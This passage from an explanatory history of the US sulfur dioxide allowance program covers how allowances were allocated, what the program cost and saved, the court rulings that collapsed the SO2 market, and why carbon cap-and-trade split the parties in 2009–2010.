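The simulation is a plausibility check and doesn't prove that the allocation was the one most members wanted. For any division of a fixed total, someone can design another that takes a little from a minority and gives it to a majority. The simulation also ignores favors between members. Ending North Dakota's special treatment would have helped every other state slightly but infuriated the chairman of the Senate committee.

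### What predicted a state's share

Joskow and Schmalensee then used regressions, a statistical method for relating an outcome to several possible causes, to explain why some states did better than the benchmarks in Phase II. Their data covered 47 states and the District of Columbia. Four variables measured how dirty a state was, including its emission rate and its number of high-sulfur coal miners. Three measured political influence: the state's importance in a close presidential election, an important and competitive race for governor in 1990, and leading positions on the House Energy and Commerce Committee or its subcommittees.

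They ran 12 regressions, pairing each measure of dirtiness with each measure of influence. In all 12, dirtier states did worse and more influential states did better, and all the effects were statistically significant. In one version, each leading position in the House committee was associated with about 30,000 more allowances a year. In another, each extra pound of SO2 per mmBtu in a state's average emission rate was associated with about 9,000 fewer.

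The measures within each group were too closely related to tell which one mattered. The 12 simple regressions each explained between 18 and 40 percent of the differences among states, leaving most of the variation unexplained. Membership on the main committees and party leadership positions did not reliably help.

Dirty states may have done badly partly because the delegations from West Virginia, Pennsylvania and Kentucky put miners' benefits and scrubber bonuses ahead of allowances. Some states may also have traded Phase II allowances for Phase I allowances, which arrived sooner. When the two phases are added together and the later one is discounted, dirty states still do worse, but the difference is not statistically significant. That calculation leaves out the scrubber bonuses, which went mostly to high-emission states. The dirty states' loss is clear in Phase II but less clear over the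 whole program.

### Free allowances and votes

These results count against the idea that Congress won over the coal states by giving them an unusually generous share. They don't test the weaker claim that giving allowances away reduced opposition compared with selling them, because every benchmark is also a free allocation. Even under the actual law, dirty units received about 4.7 million allowances a year, worth roughly $950 million at $200 each. If the government had sold them, as some later proposals for carbon permits would have done, the companies would have had to pay that money as well as clean up. They may have accepted the program partly because it spared them this expense.

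The Senate's vote on April 3, 1990, offers little support for either version. Both senators from Illinois, which did well in both phases, voted against the bill, while all four senators from Pennsylvania and Georgia, which did poorly in both, voted for it. Senators could not have known exactly what their states would get, because the conferees changed the allocations after the vote, including by adding the Midwest's extra 200,000 allowances.

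## What the program achieved and what it cost

When Congress divided up the allowances in 1990, utilities and officials expected both the cleanup and the allowances to be expensive. Power plants then cut their emissions sooner than the law required and spent far less than EPA had forecast. Economists disagree about how much of the saving came from the market.

### Emissions and compliance

Power plants' SO2 emissions fell 36 percent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, according to Schmalensee and Stavins. Electricity generation from coal rose 25 percent over the same period, so emissions per unit of coal power fell by roughly half.

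Much of the cut in sulfur dioxide emissions came early. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had campaigned for the program, found that from 1995 through 1999 Phase I plants emitted far less than the law allowed. Many owners had very dirty plants where the first cuts were cheap, and they banked the spare allowances for Phase II. Chan and colleagues quote a participant at a 2011 Harvard workshop who said that 40 years of clean air regulation had produced no comparable cut in so short a time.

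Companies then used the allowances they had saved, so power plants emitted 10.2 million tons in 2002 although EPA was issuing only about 9.4 million allowances a year. Annual emissions did not reach the permanent cap of 8.95 million tons until 2007. They fell further, to 5.1 million tons by 2010, in response to a newer, stricter rule.

Some of the decline would have happened without the program. Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues (2000), in *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities*, note that plants were already emitting less SO2 per unit of fuel by 1993, which they attribute mainly to cheaper low-sulfur coal. They estimate that the cut needed to reach the cap was about 2 million tons smaller than people had expected in 1989.

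Compliance was close to 100 percent. A workshop participant who had opposed the expensive smokestack monitors told the Harvard group that he came to see them as central to the program's legitimacy. The monitors also made the cap a little tighter, because in 1995 they recorded about 7 percent more SO2 than the older method, which estimated emissions from the fuel a plant burned.

### What an allowance cost

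In 1990 EPA's consultants expected that removing the last ton of sulfur dioxide needed to meet the Phase II cap would cost between $579 and $760 in 1995 dollars. Carol Browner, who ran EPA under President Clinton, said in 1997 that industry had predicted $1,500. The first auction, in 1993, suggested that both estimates were too high, and several companies canceled orders for scrubbers. In 1995 and 1996 allowances sold for about $90 a ton. The price stayed at or below $200 through 2003, then rose as companies anticipated stricter limits.

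Browner and Janet Yellen, then the chair of the president's Council of Economic Advisers, both cited the low price as evidence that the market had worked. Carlson and colleagues call this argument flawed. A low price shows that the forecasts were too high, but not that trading was the reason. The price also reflects only the companies that trade. If half the utilities ignored the market and overspent on their own plants, the other half could still be trading allowances at $90.

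### Why it cost less than EPA expected

In 1990 EPA forecast that the program would cost $6.1 billion a year. In 1998 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, put the cost at $1.7 billion, and the think tank Resources for the Future put it at $1.1 billion. The usual comparison with $6.1 billion somewhat exaggerates EPA's error, because that figure was near the top of the agency's range. Carlson and colleagues convert the agency's 1990 study to 1995 dollars and get a range of $2.3 billion to $5.9 billion. They estimate the cost in 2010 at $1.04 billion. Two of them worked at Resources for the Future, so their estimate is not very independent of the think tank's.

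The largest reason for the lower cost was railroad deregulation, which was unrelated to acid rain. The Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal agency, set freight rates until 1976. Laws passed in 1976 and 1980 let railroads set their own rates and sign private contracts with customers, and the cost of shipping coal fell sharply.

This mattered most for the Powder River Basin, in Wyoming and Montana. Its coal is cheaper to mine and lower in sulfur than coal from the country's other two main deposits, the Illinois Basin and Central Appalachia. But most coal plants are along or east of the Mississippi, so freight costs had kept many of them from buying it.

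Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, estimated the delivered cost of each type of coal around 2002. (This is a different Chan from the one who wrote up the Harvard workshop.) In the Midwest, Powder River coal averaged 97 cents per million Btu and high-sulfur coal from northern Appalachia averaged 116 cents. In the Northeast, Powder River coal was more expensive, at 135 cents compared with 112 for the Appalachian coal.

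Switching to low-sulfur coal cost money even in the Midwest, because boilers designed for high-sulfur coal needed modifications to burn Powder River coal efficiently. These added about 48 cents per million Btu on average, which may partly explain why utilities were slow to switch where the cleaner coal looked like a bargain. Carlson and colleagues calculate that utilities could have saved $443 million in 1995 just by buying cheaper low-sulfur coal, but saved only a quarter of that.

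Carlson and colleagues estimated that a typical Phase I unit paid about $360 to remove its last ton of SO2 in 1985. By 1995 the unit had cut its emissions from 27,000 to 21,000 tons a year, which should have made the next ton more expensive to remove, but that ton cost only about half as much as in 1985. Cheaper fuel accounted for about 80 percent of the downward shift in the cost curve and better technology for the other 20 percent. Fuel switching or blending produced 59 percent of the Phase I cuts, while scrubbers, at only 27 of the 263 units, produced 28 percent.

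EPA also made ordinary forecasting errors. It expected companies to add scrubbers to 37 existing units, but they added 28, and it did not foresee that the cost of scrubbing would fall by 50 percent.

The program's low cost greatly eased the regional dispute that had blocked the bills of the 1980s. Midwestern utilities did most of the cutting, but Chan and colleagues found no substantial change in their electricity rates relative to other regions'. Congress did not know in 1990 that the cost would be so low, so the low cost cannot explain how anyone voted.

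### How much the market saved

Economists estimate how much the market saved by comparing the program's cost with that of a hypothetical rule. Schmalensee and Stavins put the savings at 15 to 90 percent, based on studies by Carlson and colleagues, by a team led by the MIT economist Denny Ellerman, and by the economist Nathaniel Keohane. The range is wide mainly because the studies used different hypothetical rules and covered different years.

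Carlson and colleagues used data from 1985 to 1994 to estimate what it cost each unit to cut another ton by changing its coal. They then calculated that the cheapest way for all units together to meet the full cap in 2010 would cost $1.04 billion a year, assuming that coal prices stayed at their 1995 level and technology kept improving. Reaching the same total would have cost $2.6 billion a year if the government had forced more old plants to install scrubbers, and $1.82 billion if it had set one emission rate for every plant and let each decide how to meet it. The program's estimated saving is therefore 60 percent against the first rule and 43 percent against the second.

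These are forecasts of what a perfect market would save. For 1995 and 1996, the researchers compared their cheapest solution with what utilities had actually done, and found that the program cost slightly more than a single emission rate would have. They offer some reasons for the utilities' higher costs. Many utilities had long-term coal contracts, few had traded before, and state regulators gave some of them poor incentives. Some states approved spending on scrubbers in advance to protect coal miners' jobs but left it unclear whether a utility could recover the cost of other ways of cutting emissions.

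Ellerman's team, which included Joskow and Schmalensee, was more optimistic. It forecast annual savings of $360 million in Phase I and $1.92 billion in Phase II, compared with a single emission rate. Schmalensee had helped prepare the original proposal.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimated that holding 761 coal units to a single emission rate in 2002 would have cost about $200 million more than the allowance program, for the same total emissions. The difference was about a fifth of what the units were spending to comply. By 2002 the program covered nearly all plants, and EPA had not yet announced tighter limits. The federal standards for new plants did not cover the units studied, and each could buy from 36 combinations of coal regions, with or without a scrubber. The researchers used the owners' actual choices to infer how they weighed the price of coal, scrubbers, boiler changes and allowances.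 They then modeled what each unit would have chosen under the single rate, with no allowance price.

| Estimate | Alternative rule | Cost of the rule | Cost of the program | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast for 2010 | Forced scrubbing | $2.6 billion | $1.04 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Carlson and colleagues, forecast for 2010 | One emission rate | $1.82 billion | $1.04 billion | $784 million |
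| Carlson and colleagues, 1995 | One emission rate | $802 million | $832 million | −$30 million |
| Carlson and colleagues, 1996 | One emission rate | $777 million | $910 million | −$133 million |
| Chan, Chupp and colleagues, 2002 | One emission rate | about $1.2 billion | about $1.0 billion | $200 million |

The estimated savings for 2002 are a fraction of what either earlier team forecast for Phase II. The economist Maureen Cropper worked on both the 2002 estimate and the Carlson study. The 2002 estimate is probably too low, because the 761 units emitted 40 percent more than their allowances for that year, partly by using banked ones, which made the equivalent rule lenient and cheap to meet. The model also leaves out the value of banking allowances. Still, some of the gap is a real shortfall in savings. Fourteen of the units installed scrubbers after 1995 at a cost of $247 to $1,702 per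 ton, when they could have bought allowances for about $160. Chan, Chupp and colleagues estimate that these scrubbers wasted $88 million in 2002.

### Trading or flexibility

Carlson and colleagues calculate savings of $1.6 billion compared with forced scrubbing. About half comes from letting each plant choose its own method, which an ordinary emission-rate rule also allows, and the rest from letting some plants emit more than others, which such a rule does not. They conclude that the main source of cost reductions was the flexibility to use cheaper coal and better technology, "rather than trading per se".

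Even the second half does not depend entirely on a market between companies. If one utility owned both plants in the earlier example, it could clean up plant A completely, leave plant B alone, and save the same $4 million without selling a permit to anyone. A rule that capped each company's total emissions would allow that saving too. Neither study separates what companies saved by shifting emissions among their own plants from what they saved by trading with each other.

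Companies traded with each other, though slowly at first. By March 1998 unrelated parties had traded 20.3 million allowances, according to Chan and colleagues. In 2002 the 761 units studied by Chan, Chupp and colleagues emitted about 2 million tons more than their allocation for that year, and they covered two-thirds of the difference with allowances from other units. Privately owned units were net buyers and publicly owned ones were net sellers, so at least some of these allowances changed owners.

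The market may also have caused some of the improvements that the studies credit to technology. Blending two kinds of coal often cuts a plant's emissions by less than a strict rule would require, so engineers under such a rule would have had little reason to improve blending. With allowances for sale, a partial cut was worth making. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they probably underestimated the savings.

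How much credit the market deserves also depends on what Congress would otherwise have passed. A 1983 bill from Gerry Sikorski and Henry Waxman would have required scrubbers at the 50 dirtiest plants, at an estimated cost of $7.9 billion to $11.5 billion a year in 1995 dollars. The program cost far less than that, but its advantage would have been much smaller over the more flexible House bill of 1986, which would also have let utilities buy Powder River coal.

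### Lungs and lakes

In 1990 some economists expected the program's benefits to roughly equal its costs. Schmalensee and Stavins report later estimates of $59 billion to $116 billion a year in benefits and $0.5 billion to $2 billion a year in costs. They say the government did "the right thing for the wrong reason", because more than 95 percent of the benefits are unrelated to acid rain. Those benefits come mainly from people breathing in fewer fine sulfate particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across and form in the air from SO2. The evidence that such particles kill people grew rapidly during the 1990s, after Congress had passed the law.

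Researchers estimate the dollar damage from SO2 by modeling how each plant's emissions change the concentration of fine particles in each county, using health studies to convert those changes into early deaths, and multiplying the deaths by a dollar value per life. Chan, Chupp and colleagues did this for the 10.2 million tons that plants still emitted in 2002. They estimate that these emissions caused about 21,000 early deaths and, at $6 million per life, $120 billion in damage. A value of $2 million per life lowers the damage estimate to $46 billion, and a different health study raises it to $190 billion.

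These figures imply that each ton still emitted did about $12,000 of damage, or about $4,500 at the lowest value of a life, while a company could buy the right to emit it for about $160. The uncertainty is large but far smaller than that gap. If officials had known this in 1989, the "elbow" of the cost curve would have been a poor reason to stop at 10 million tons, let alone 8 million. Chan and colleagues think policymakers might have chosen a lower cap. Congress had also not given EPA the power to tighten the cap as the evidence arrived, which later contributed to the market's collapse.

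The rain in the Northeast became measurably less acidic, but the lakes improved much more slowly than the air. Ecosystems take much longer to recover than scientists had thought, partly because acid washes nutrients out of the soil, and these take a long time to build up again. Most estimates put the benefits to ecosystems below the program's cost, though a 2006 study found that recovery in the Adirondacks alone could justify the cost. Low estimates arise partly because economists find it much harder to put a price on a lake with trout than on a hospital visit.

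Hardly any legislators in 1990 knew that the law would prevent tens of thousands of deaths, so its largest benefit played almost no part in the politics of that year.

### Where the sulfur went

Schmalensee and Stavins report no significant "hot spots" of dangerous pollution, which some people had feared trading would create. The national cap forced large cuts in the Midwest, where most of the sulfur came from, and the older limits on SO2 in local air still applied to every plant.

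However, trading moved pollution toward more populated areas. Chan, Chupp and colleagues compared actual emissions in 2002 with a scenario in which every unit emitted only its own allocation plus the banked allowances it used that year. Total emissions were the same in both cases, but trading added $2.1 billion in health damage, or 1.8 percent, and about 390 early deaths. Under their other assumptions about health and the value of life, the added damage ranged from $750 million to $3.4 billion. Plants west of the Mississippi, close to low-sulfur coal and far from big cities, sold allowances to plants in states such as Ohio, Pennsylvania and West Virginia. Damage rose by 5 to 10 percent in central and eastern Pennsylvania, northern Virginia and most of Maryland.

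This finding is consistent with the one about hot spots. The rise reached millions of people but was small in most of the affected counties, so a search for dangerous local peaks would not detect it.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues warn against concluding from the $2.1 billion in damage and $200 million in savings that trading did more harm than good, because the savings cover 761 units and the damage covers every unit in the program. For those 761 units, health damage was $170 million lower under the program than under a conventional rule setting a single emission rate. That rule would also have let some plants near cities emit more, since plants already below the limit could have raised their emissions.

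The scenario without trading is also artificial, because it assumes that clean plants would have emitted everything Congress allowed them. California's plants held far more allowances than they needed, and state rules would probably have stopped them from emitting that much. Without trading, many of those allowances would have gone unused, and total emissions would have been lower. Trading let plants elsewhere emit more sulfur by using the extra allowances that Congress had granted to clean states as a favor. The harm from trading may therefore be somewhat larger than $2.1 billion, but it is still small next to the tens of billions of dollars a year that the cut in total emissions was worth.

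New York tried to address the problem on its own by setting stricter standards, which it defended in a long legal fight. But when a state makes its own plants cut emissions further, they can sell their spare allowances to plants elsewhere, so total emissions do not change.

The economists' remedy is to weight allowances by the harm a ton does where it is emitted. If a ton emitted near Pittsburgh does three times as much harm as a ton in Wyoming, a Pittsburgh plant would need three Wyoming allowances for each ton it emits. This system is similar to, but simpler than, the location-based permits that Montgomery analyzed in 1972. It would have reduced the health damage but raised costs for the coal states that had resisted acid rain controls for a decade.

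## How courts and later rules ended the SO2 market

By the late 1990s it was widely recognized that power plants would have to cut SO2 well below the 8.95 million tons a year that Congress had allowed. Scientists had linked the gas to deadly fine particles, and other parts of the Clean Air Act required states to reduce them. EPA could also see from allowance prices that further cuts were cheap. Schmalensee and Stavins call this information revolutionary, because regulators had never before had a running measure of the cost of removing one more ton. But Congress had written the cap into the law and given EPA no power to change it, even when new information about benefits or costs emerged.

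A president who wanted to lower the cap had to either persuade Congress to amend the law or find authority elsewhere in the Clean Air Act. George W. Bush, whose father had signed the 1990 law, tried both.

### Clear Skies and the Clean Air Interstate Rule

In early 2002 Bush proposed the Clear Skies Act, which would have greatly tightened the SO2 cap. The bill failed in committee in March 2005. Allowance prices had not reacted to the proposal, which suggests that traders did not expect it to pass.

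Two months later EPA issued the Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR), which covered 28 eastern states and the District of Columbia and aimed to cut SO2 emissions to 70 percent below their 2003 level. *Clean Air After the CAIR Decision* (McCarthy, Parker and Meltz 2008), a report for Congress, notes that the rule was widely regarded as the administration's most significant environmental measure.

EPA based CAIR on a clause in the part of the Act that deals with local air quality. The clause requires each state to stop its polluters from contributing significantly to violations of the air standards in other states. CAIR's SO2 limits applied to any state that added at least 0.2 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter to the air of a downwind area in violation, which was a little over 1 percent of the 15-microgram standard.

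EPA kept the acid rain allowances rather than creating a new SO2 permit, but reduced the emissions each one covered. A power plant in a covered state would have to surrender two allowances for every ton it emitted from 2010, and about 2.9 from 2015, which cut permitted emissions by 50 percent and then 65 percent. (The court's opinion gives the second ratio as 2.68, apparently a slip for 2.86, which is 1 divided by 0.35.) The coal unit in the earlier example, after switching to cleaner coal, emits 12,000 tons a year and receives about 10,800 allowances. To cover a year's emissions, it would have needed 24,000 allowances issued for 2010 or about 34,300 issued for 2015.

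EPA had a practical reason to reuse the old acid rain allowances. Under a separate program, eastern plants would have cut their emissions to comply and had many of these allowances left over. The price would have dropped, and plants in states outside the rule could have bought the leftover allowances and emitted more.

### Allowances at $1,200

Companies could save acid rain allowances for use under CAIR, so they had good reason to buy them before the rule took effect. The average price at EPA's yearly auction rose from $273 in 2004 to about $700 in 2005. Later in 2005, allowances traded for more than $1,200.

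Other factors besides the rule also raised allowance prices. Cheap rail freight had helped keep the program's costs low in the 1990s, but in May 2005 track failures on both railroads that carried coal out of the Powder River Basin disrupted deliveries to the Midwest, and by December low-sulfur coal there cost three times as much as a year before. Some utilities went back to high-sulfur eastern coal and needed more allowances to cover it. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita reduced natural gas supplies that autumn, and tax and utility rules discouraged some companies from selling the allowances they held.

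The price then dropped as fast as it had risen. Gas supplies recovered, companies had installed enough scrubbers to comply with CAIR, EPA announced that it would re-examine the rule, and traders began to expect lawsuits. All the leading presidential candidates in 2007 also supported a cap on carbon dioxide, which would have reduced coal burning and with it the need for SO2 allowances. By the summer of 2008, before any court had ruled, an allowance cost $315, and roughly three-quarters of the fall from the peak had already happened.

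### Why the court struck the rule down

North Carolina sued because it was downwind of other states' power plants and doubted that CAIR would make those plants clean up. Several utilities sued because the rule reduced the value of their allowances. The Environmental Defense Fund, which had drafted the original trading plan, joined the case on EPA's side. The federal appeals court in Washington decided the case on July 11, 2008.

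In *State of North Carolina v. EPA* (2008), the D.C. Circuit used an example to explain the main problem with the Clean Air Interstate Rule (CAIR). Power plants in Alabama contributed to unhealthy air in Davidson County, North Carolina. Under CAIR, they could buy enough allowances to cover all their emissions instead of cutting any, and the air in Davidson County would not improve. The Act forbids pollution from sources "within the State" that harms another state. The judges read this as a duty on each upwind state, but CAIR guaranteed only that the region as a whole would cut its emissions.

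EPA's computer models showed that plants upwind of North Carolina would reduce their emissions. The judges acknowledged that CAIR might achieve the law's goal, but they held that a rule EPA presented as a complete remedy had to require the cuts. North Carolina had objected to trading with no limit on how much of its duty a state could meet by buying allowances, but it had not claimed that all trading was illegal.

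EPA argued that each state's initial number of allowances hardly mattered, because trading would lead to the same regional total at the same low cost. This is the independence property, which had let Congress hand out allowances as favors in 1990 without harming the environment. The court answered that the distribution mattered here because the law was about individual states. The judges also doubted that trading would be cheap enough for the property to hold.

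The court objected even more plainly to favors in the part of the rule on nitrogen oxides (NOx). EPA had given coal-burning states extra NOx allowances because their plants faced a heavier burden. Louisiana, which burned more oil and gas, received 29,593 tons instead of the 42,319 it would have received under a formula that treated all fuels equally. The court found that EPA had no authority to make one state help pay for another's cleanup in the name of fairness. Congress had done much the same throughout Title IV, but nobody could challenge that on this ground because Congress was writing the law rather than carrying it out.

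The utilities won as well. The court found no law that let EPA cancel acid rain allowances or require companies to surrender extra ones. The 1990 law preserves the power of "the United States" to terminate allowances, but EPA agreed that this provision gave the agency no authority. The court also called the 50 and 65 percent cuts arbitrary. They were percentages of a cap that Congress had based on 1985–87 fuel use to deal with acid rain, and EPA had not explained how they related to particles in the air in 2015. In a footnote, the judges noted that EPA's analysis of the Clear Skies bill had considered "coincidentally" similar cuts of 50 and 67 percent.

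North Carolina had asked the court to send most of the rule back to EPA for repair. Instead, the judges struck down all of it, because EPA had always described CAIR as a single program whose parts depended on each other. The utilities had established that EPA could not take their allowances away, but the price of an allowance fell from $315 to $115 that day. Traders had been paying for the scarcity that CAIR would create, and without the rule each allowance would again cover a full ton.

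In December the court changed its remedy and left CAIR in force until EPA could replace it, because a flawed rule protected the environment better than no rule, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *North Carolina v. EPA* (2008). The market did not recover, because any replacement would have to restrict trading between states. The average price of an allowance at EPA's auction fell from $390 in 2008 to $70 in 2009.

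### The Cross-State rule and the mercury standards

The Obama administration proposed a replacement in July 2010 and issued it a year later as the Cross-State Air Pollution Rule. The rule set a separate SO2 limit for each state and allowed only limited trading across state lines. It also required new allowances, so companies could not comply by using the acid rain allowances they had saved. Utilities under strict state limits had to cut their emissions so far that they held more acid rain allowances than they needed.

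Twenty-seven states and 18 other parties challenged this rule too. In August 2012 the D.C. Circuit struck it down, partly because EPA had not divided the cuts according to each state's contribution to pollution downwind. The Supreme Court reversed the decision six to two in April 2014. The Act does not specify how to divide the cuts when several states pollute the same city, so the justices allowed EPA to require whatever cuts each state could make below a given cost per ton. A state that had already cleaned up its plants would not have to make very expensive cuts just because some of its smoke still reached the city.

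The ruling made cost central to the policy again, as economists had always wanted. But the rule it upheld limited trading, and acid rain allowances were almost worthless by the time the rule took effect in 2015.

EPA's new standards for mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, due to take effect around the same time, do not allow trading. Equipment that removes acid gases also removes SO2, so a plant that met these standards would often emit less SO2 than the Cross-State rule allowed. For this reason, Schmalensee and Stavins expected the Cross-State limits to stop constraining emissions in one of the rule's two SO2 trading zones.

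The program's success also reduced the need for a market, because plants that all have scrubbers face similar costs and gain little by trading.

EPA publishes the results of every auction under titles such as *2012 SO2 Allowance Auction*. The table gives the clearing price, which is the lowest winning bid, for allowances that buyers could use the same year.

| Year | Clearing price | Bidders |
|---|---|---|
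| 1996 | $66.05 | 42 |
| 2005 | $690.00 | 31 |
| 2006 | $860.07 | 22 |
| 2011 | $2.00 | 9 |
| 2012 | $0.56 | 13 |
| 2014 | $0.35 | 9 |
| 2015 | $0.11 | 5 |
| 2024 | $0.02 | 1 |
| 2025 | $0.01 | 1 |
| 2026 | no bids | 0 |

### What is left of the program

The Acid Rain Program is still law, and power plants must cover their emissions with allowances. EPA still auctions allowances every year but cannot set a minimum price, according to its instructions to bidders (EPA 2026). In March 2025 a single bidder, whom EPA lists only as "J. M.", bought all 250,000 allowances on offer for a penny each, or $2,500 in total. The 125,000 for use that year would have cost about $107 million at the 2006 price. The 34th auction, on March 31, 2026, received no bids.

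A price of zero means the 1990 cap no longer constrains anyone. Emissions were already far below the cap in 2010, before the Cross-State and mercury rules took effect.

Recent policy changes in this area concern NOx. In March 2025 EPA announced that it was rolling back the Good Neighbor Plan, a 2023 rule that limited NOx from upwind states, according to Xpansiv's *Cross State Air Pollution Rule* (2025), a market report for traders. The rollback does not affect SO2 allowances. Utilities have little reason to campaign against the acid rain cap, since compliance costs them almost nothing beyond the smokestack monitors.

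### A cap that EPA could not adjust

The fixed cap was part of the 1990 bargain. The Environmental Defense Fund would not support a bill without one, and the ratchet worked only because granting a company extra allowances could not raise the total. Companies also saved millions of allowances during Phase I, which made sense only if they trusted the government to honor them later.

An adjustable cap would have helped some utilities and hurt others. When the government tightens a cap, allowances become more valuable, so utilities that have banked them gain and utilities that have to buy them lose. Loosening the cap has the opposite effect. The coal states expected to do most of the cutting, so their senators would probably have fought hard against letting EPA tighten the cap later. The price history gives some support for keeping the cap fixed. Prices were remarkably stable for about ten years,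 while nobody expected the cap to change soon. They swung wildly once the administration began looking for a way around it, though the railroads and the hurricanes also contributed.

The fixed cap also led EPA to use a clause that Congress had written for a different problem. That clause concerns where pollution lands, but an acid rain allowance is worth the same in every state, so a conflict was likely from the start. Congress could have avoided it by scheduling later reviews or by stating that states could meet their duty to their neighbors through the national market. It is hard to say whether either provision would have survived in 1990. Legislators did not yet know about the health benefits, so few would have seen a reason to plan for deeper cuts.

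Sulfur dioxide emissions kept falling as the market collapsed, halving between 2002 and 2010 under CAIR or in anticipation of it. But the collapse hurt the prospect of making further cuts at the lowest cost, and Schmalensee and Stavins fear it also hurt investors' confidence in any market that a government creates. The owner in the earlier example saved 65,000 allowances during Phase I. If it had kept them, they would have been worth $78 million at the 2005 peak price and $36,400 at the 2012 auction price.

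## Why cap-and-trade for carbon split the parties in 2009–2010

As the SO2 market collapsed, Congress considered a much larger one for carbon dioxide. Henry Waxman, who had fought John Dingell over clean air in the 1980s, sponsored the American Clean Energy and Security Act with Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Waxman–Markey bill would have capped emissions across the whole economy, not just from power plants, and lowered the cap over several decades. The government would have auctioned 15 percent of the allowances at first and given the rest away, and the auctioned share would have risen later.

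The House passed the cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Eighty-three percent of Democrats and 4 percent of Republicans voted for it, whereas 87 percent of Republicans had voted for the clean air bill in 1990. Forty-four Democrats voted no, and the bill would have failed if four of the eight Republicans who supported it had switched.

The Senate never voted on a cap-and-trade bill in 2009 or 2010. A bill needed 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and one compromise after another fell apart. Bargaining with oil-state senators became harder in April 2010, when a BP oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Harry Reid, the Democratic leader, gave up on passing a bill in July. By then, according to the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013), no Republican senator would support any version.

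Agreement had looked possible in 2007, when John McCain, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama all backed a carbon market. Robert Stavins argued in Grist that a market should be easier to introduce for a new problem like climate change than for one the government already regulated, because no one would be defending existing rules.

But McCain was never typical of his party on this issue. His first carbon bill, written with the Democrat Joseph Lieberman, lost in the Senate by 43 to 55 in 2003, with only six Republicans in favor. A revised version lost by 38 to 60 in 2005. In the 2008 primaries, McCain's rivals attacked him over cap-and-trade, and Mitt Romney called it a big tax increase. Even before Obama took office, therefore, carbon legislation lacked the Republican support that the 1990 law had.

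### "Cap-and-tax"

Conservative Republicans and some coal-state Democrats called the bill "cap-and-tax". Their advertisements claimed that it would raise each family's gas and electricity costs by up to $3,100 a year. Only 24 percent of people in a May 2009 Rasmussen poll said they understood what "cap and trade" meant. Supporters advertised "Better Jobs, Less Pollution, and More Security" without explaining the term.

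The label "cap and tax" had some truth in it. A carbon cap works by making fossil fuels more expensive, and in a competitive market a company passes on the price of an allowance even if it got the allowance free, because using it means giving up the chance to sell it. But SO2 allowances work the same way, and Republican administrations had championed them. The elder Bush's administration had even urged other countries to trade carbon emissions. The European Union resisted at first, then built the world's largest carbon market.

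Schmalensee and Stavins think that conservatives attacked cap-and-trade itself instead of debating the risks of climate change and the cost of limiting it, and that the policy became "collateral damage". Both men had helped promote the SO2 market, so they have a motive to believe that cap-and-trade for carbon failed for reasons other than its merits. But Congress did spend little time comparing it with other ways to cut emissions.

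### Auctioned permits

Obama's first budget assumed that the government would auction every allowance and spend the revenue. Schmalensee and Stavins think this may have helped the "cap-and-tax" campaign. Under the 1990 law, the government auctioned less than 3 percent of allowances and returned the money to the utilities.

Opinion among economists and environmentalists had since moved toward auctions. Unless a cap is very strict, the allowances are usually worth much more than the cleanup costs, so companies that get them all free can make a large profit. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the government could compensate emitters in full, on average, while auctioning half the allowances at the start and all of them after 25 years.

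The 15 percent auction can't have been Waxman–Markey's main political problem, though some participants in the 2011 Harvard workshop thought it hurt the bill. The bill gave away 85 percent of its allowances at the start, far more than that estimate called for, and still won only eight Republican votes. Free allowances mattered more in the bargaining with moderate Democrats from coal and industrial regions, whose votes the sponsors needed.

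### Larger costs and fewer winners

A carbon cap would have raised costs for drivers, factories and anyone with an electric bill, while the acid rain program applied almost entirely to power plants. Opponents also asked why Americans should pay when China, India and other large emerging economies had made no commitments. That objection had not applied to acid rain, since most of the sulfur that fell on the Northeast came from American plants.

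Regional politics were also less favorable than for the 1990 law. That law had helped states that mined low-sulfur coal. But low-sulfur coal releases about as much carbon dioxide as high-sulfur coal, so a carbon cap threatened Wyoming's mines as well as West Virginia's.

Region explains the Democratic votes fairly well. Skocpol writes that everyone expected a bloc of Democrats from oil and coal states, and from states that relied on coal for electricity, to vote no. Region doesn't explain the Republican votes, because Republicans from places with little coal also opposed the bill. Scott Brown, who won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010, scored zero on environmental votes that year, while the rest of the state's delegation had nearly perfect records.

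According to Chan and colleagues, fewer members of Congress doubted climate science than worried about cost and the proper role of government, though they give no count. If they are right, many opponents objected to the cost and government role that a market is supposed to make more acceptable, and the market did not reassure them.

### How far the parties had moved apart

The environmental scores come from the League of Conservation Voters, which picks important votes each year and reports how often each member of Congress voted its way. Skocpol averaged the scores by party across both chambers. The table shows the gap between the Democratic and Republican averages, on a scale of 0 to 100.

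| Year | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 |
| 1980 | 13.5 |
| 1990 | 29 |
| 2000 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 73.5 |

The League chooses the votes, and from the 1990s it chose more on climate change, so the table does not track a fixed set of questions. But the gap grew too much for that to be the whole explanation. Charles Shipan and William Lowry also found in 2001 that the parties were diverging on the environment. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who use roll-call votes to place members on a left-right scale, have shown the same divergence on nearly every issue.

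Political scientists disagree about the causes of party polarization. Schmalensee and Stavins list four possible causes: low-turnout primaries that favor candidates from the extremes, districts drawn to be safe for one party, like-minded people moving to the same places, and the rising cost of campaigns, which protects incumbents and makes the primary the only real contest. Redistricting can't explain polarization in the Senate, because senators represent whole states.

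Voters split by party much less than their representatives did. In the early 1990s large majorities of both parties' voters told pollsters that the country spent too little on protecting the environment. From the mid-1990s to 2006 Republican and Democratic voters differed on this question by 10 to 15 points, much less than the gap in Congress. Skocpol concludes that Republican politicians were responding to business lobbies, conservative donors and activists rather than to ordinary voters.

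The health insurance law of 2010 is good evidence that a policy's Republican origins did little by then to help a Democratic president, and not only on carbon. It relied on regulated private insurance and resembled the plan Romney had signed as governor of Massachusetts. Its requirement that people buy coverage was an idea the conservative Heritage Foundation had promoted. No Republican senator voted for the law. Republican leaders had decided early in 2009 to oppose whatever Obama proposed, reasoning that their party would get no credit for cooperating.

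### What Bush got for the 1990 law

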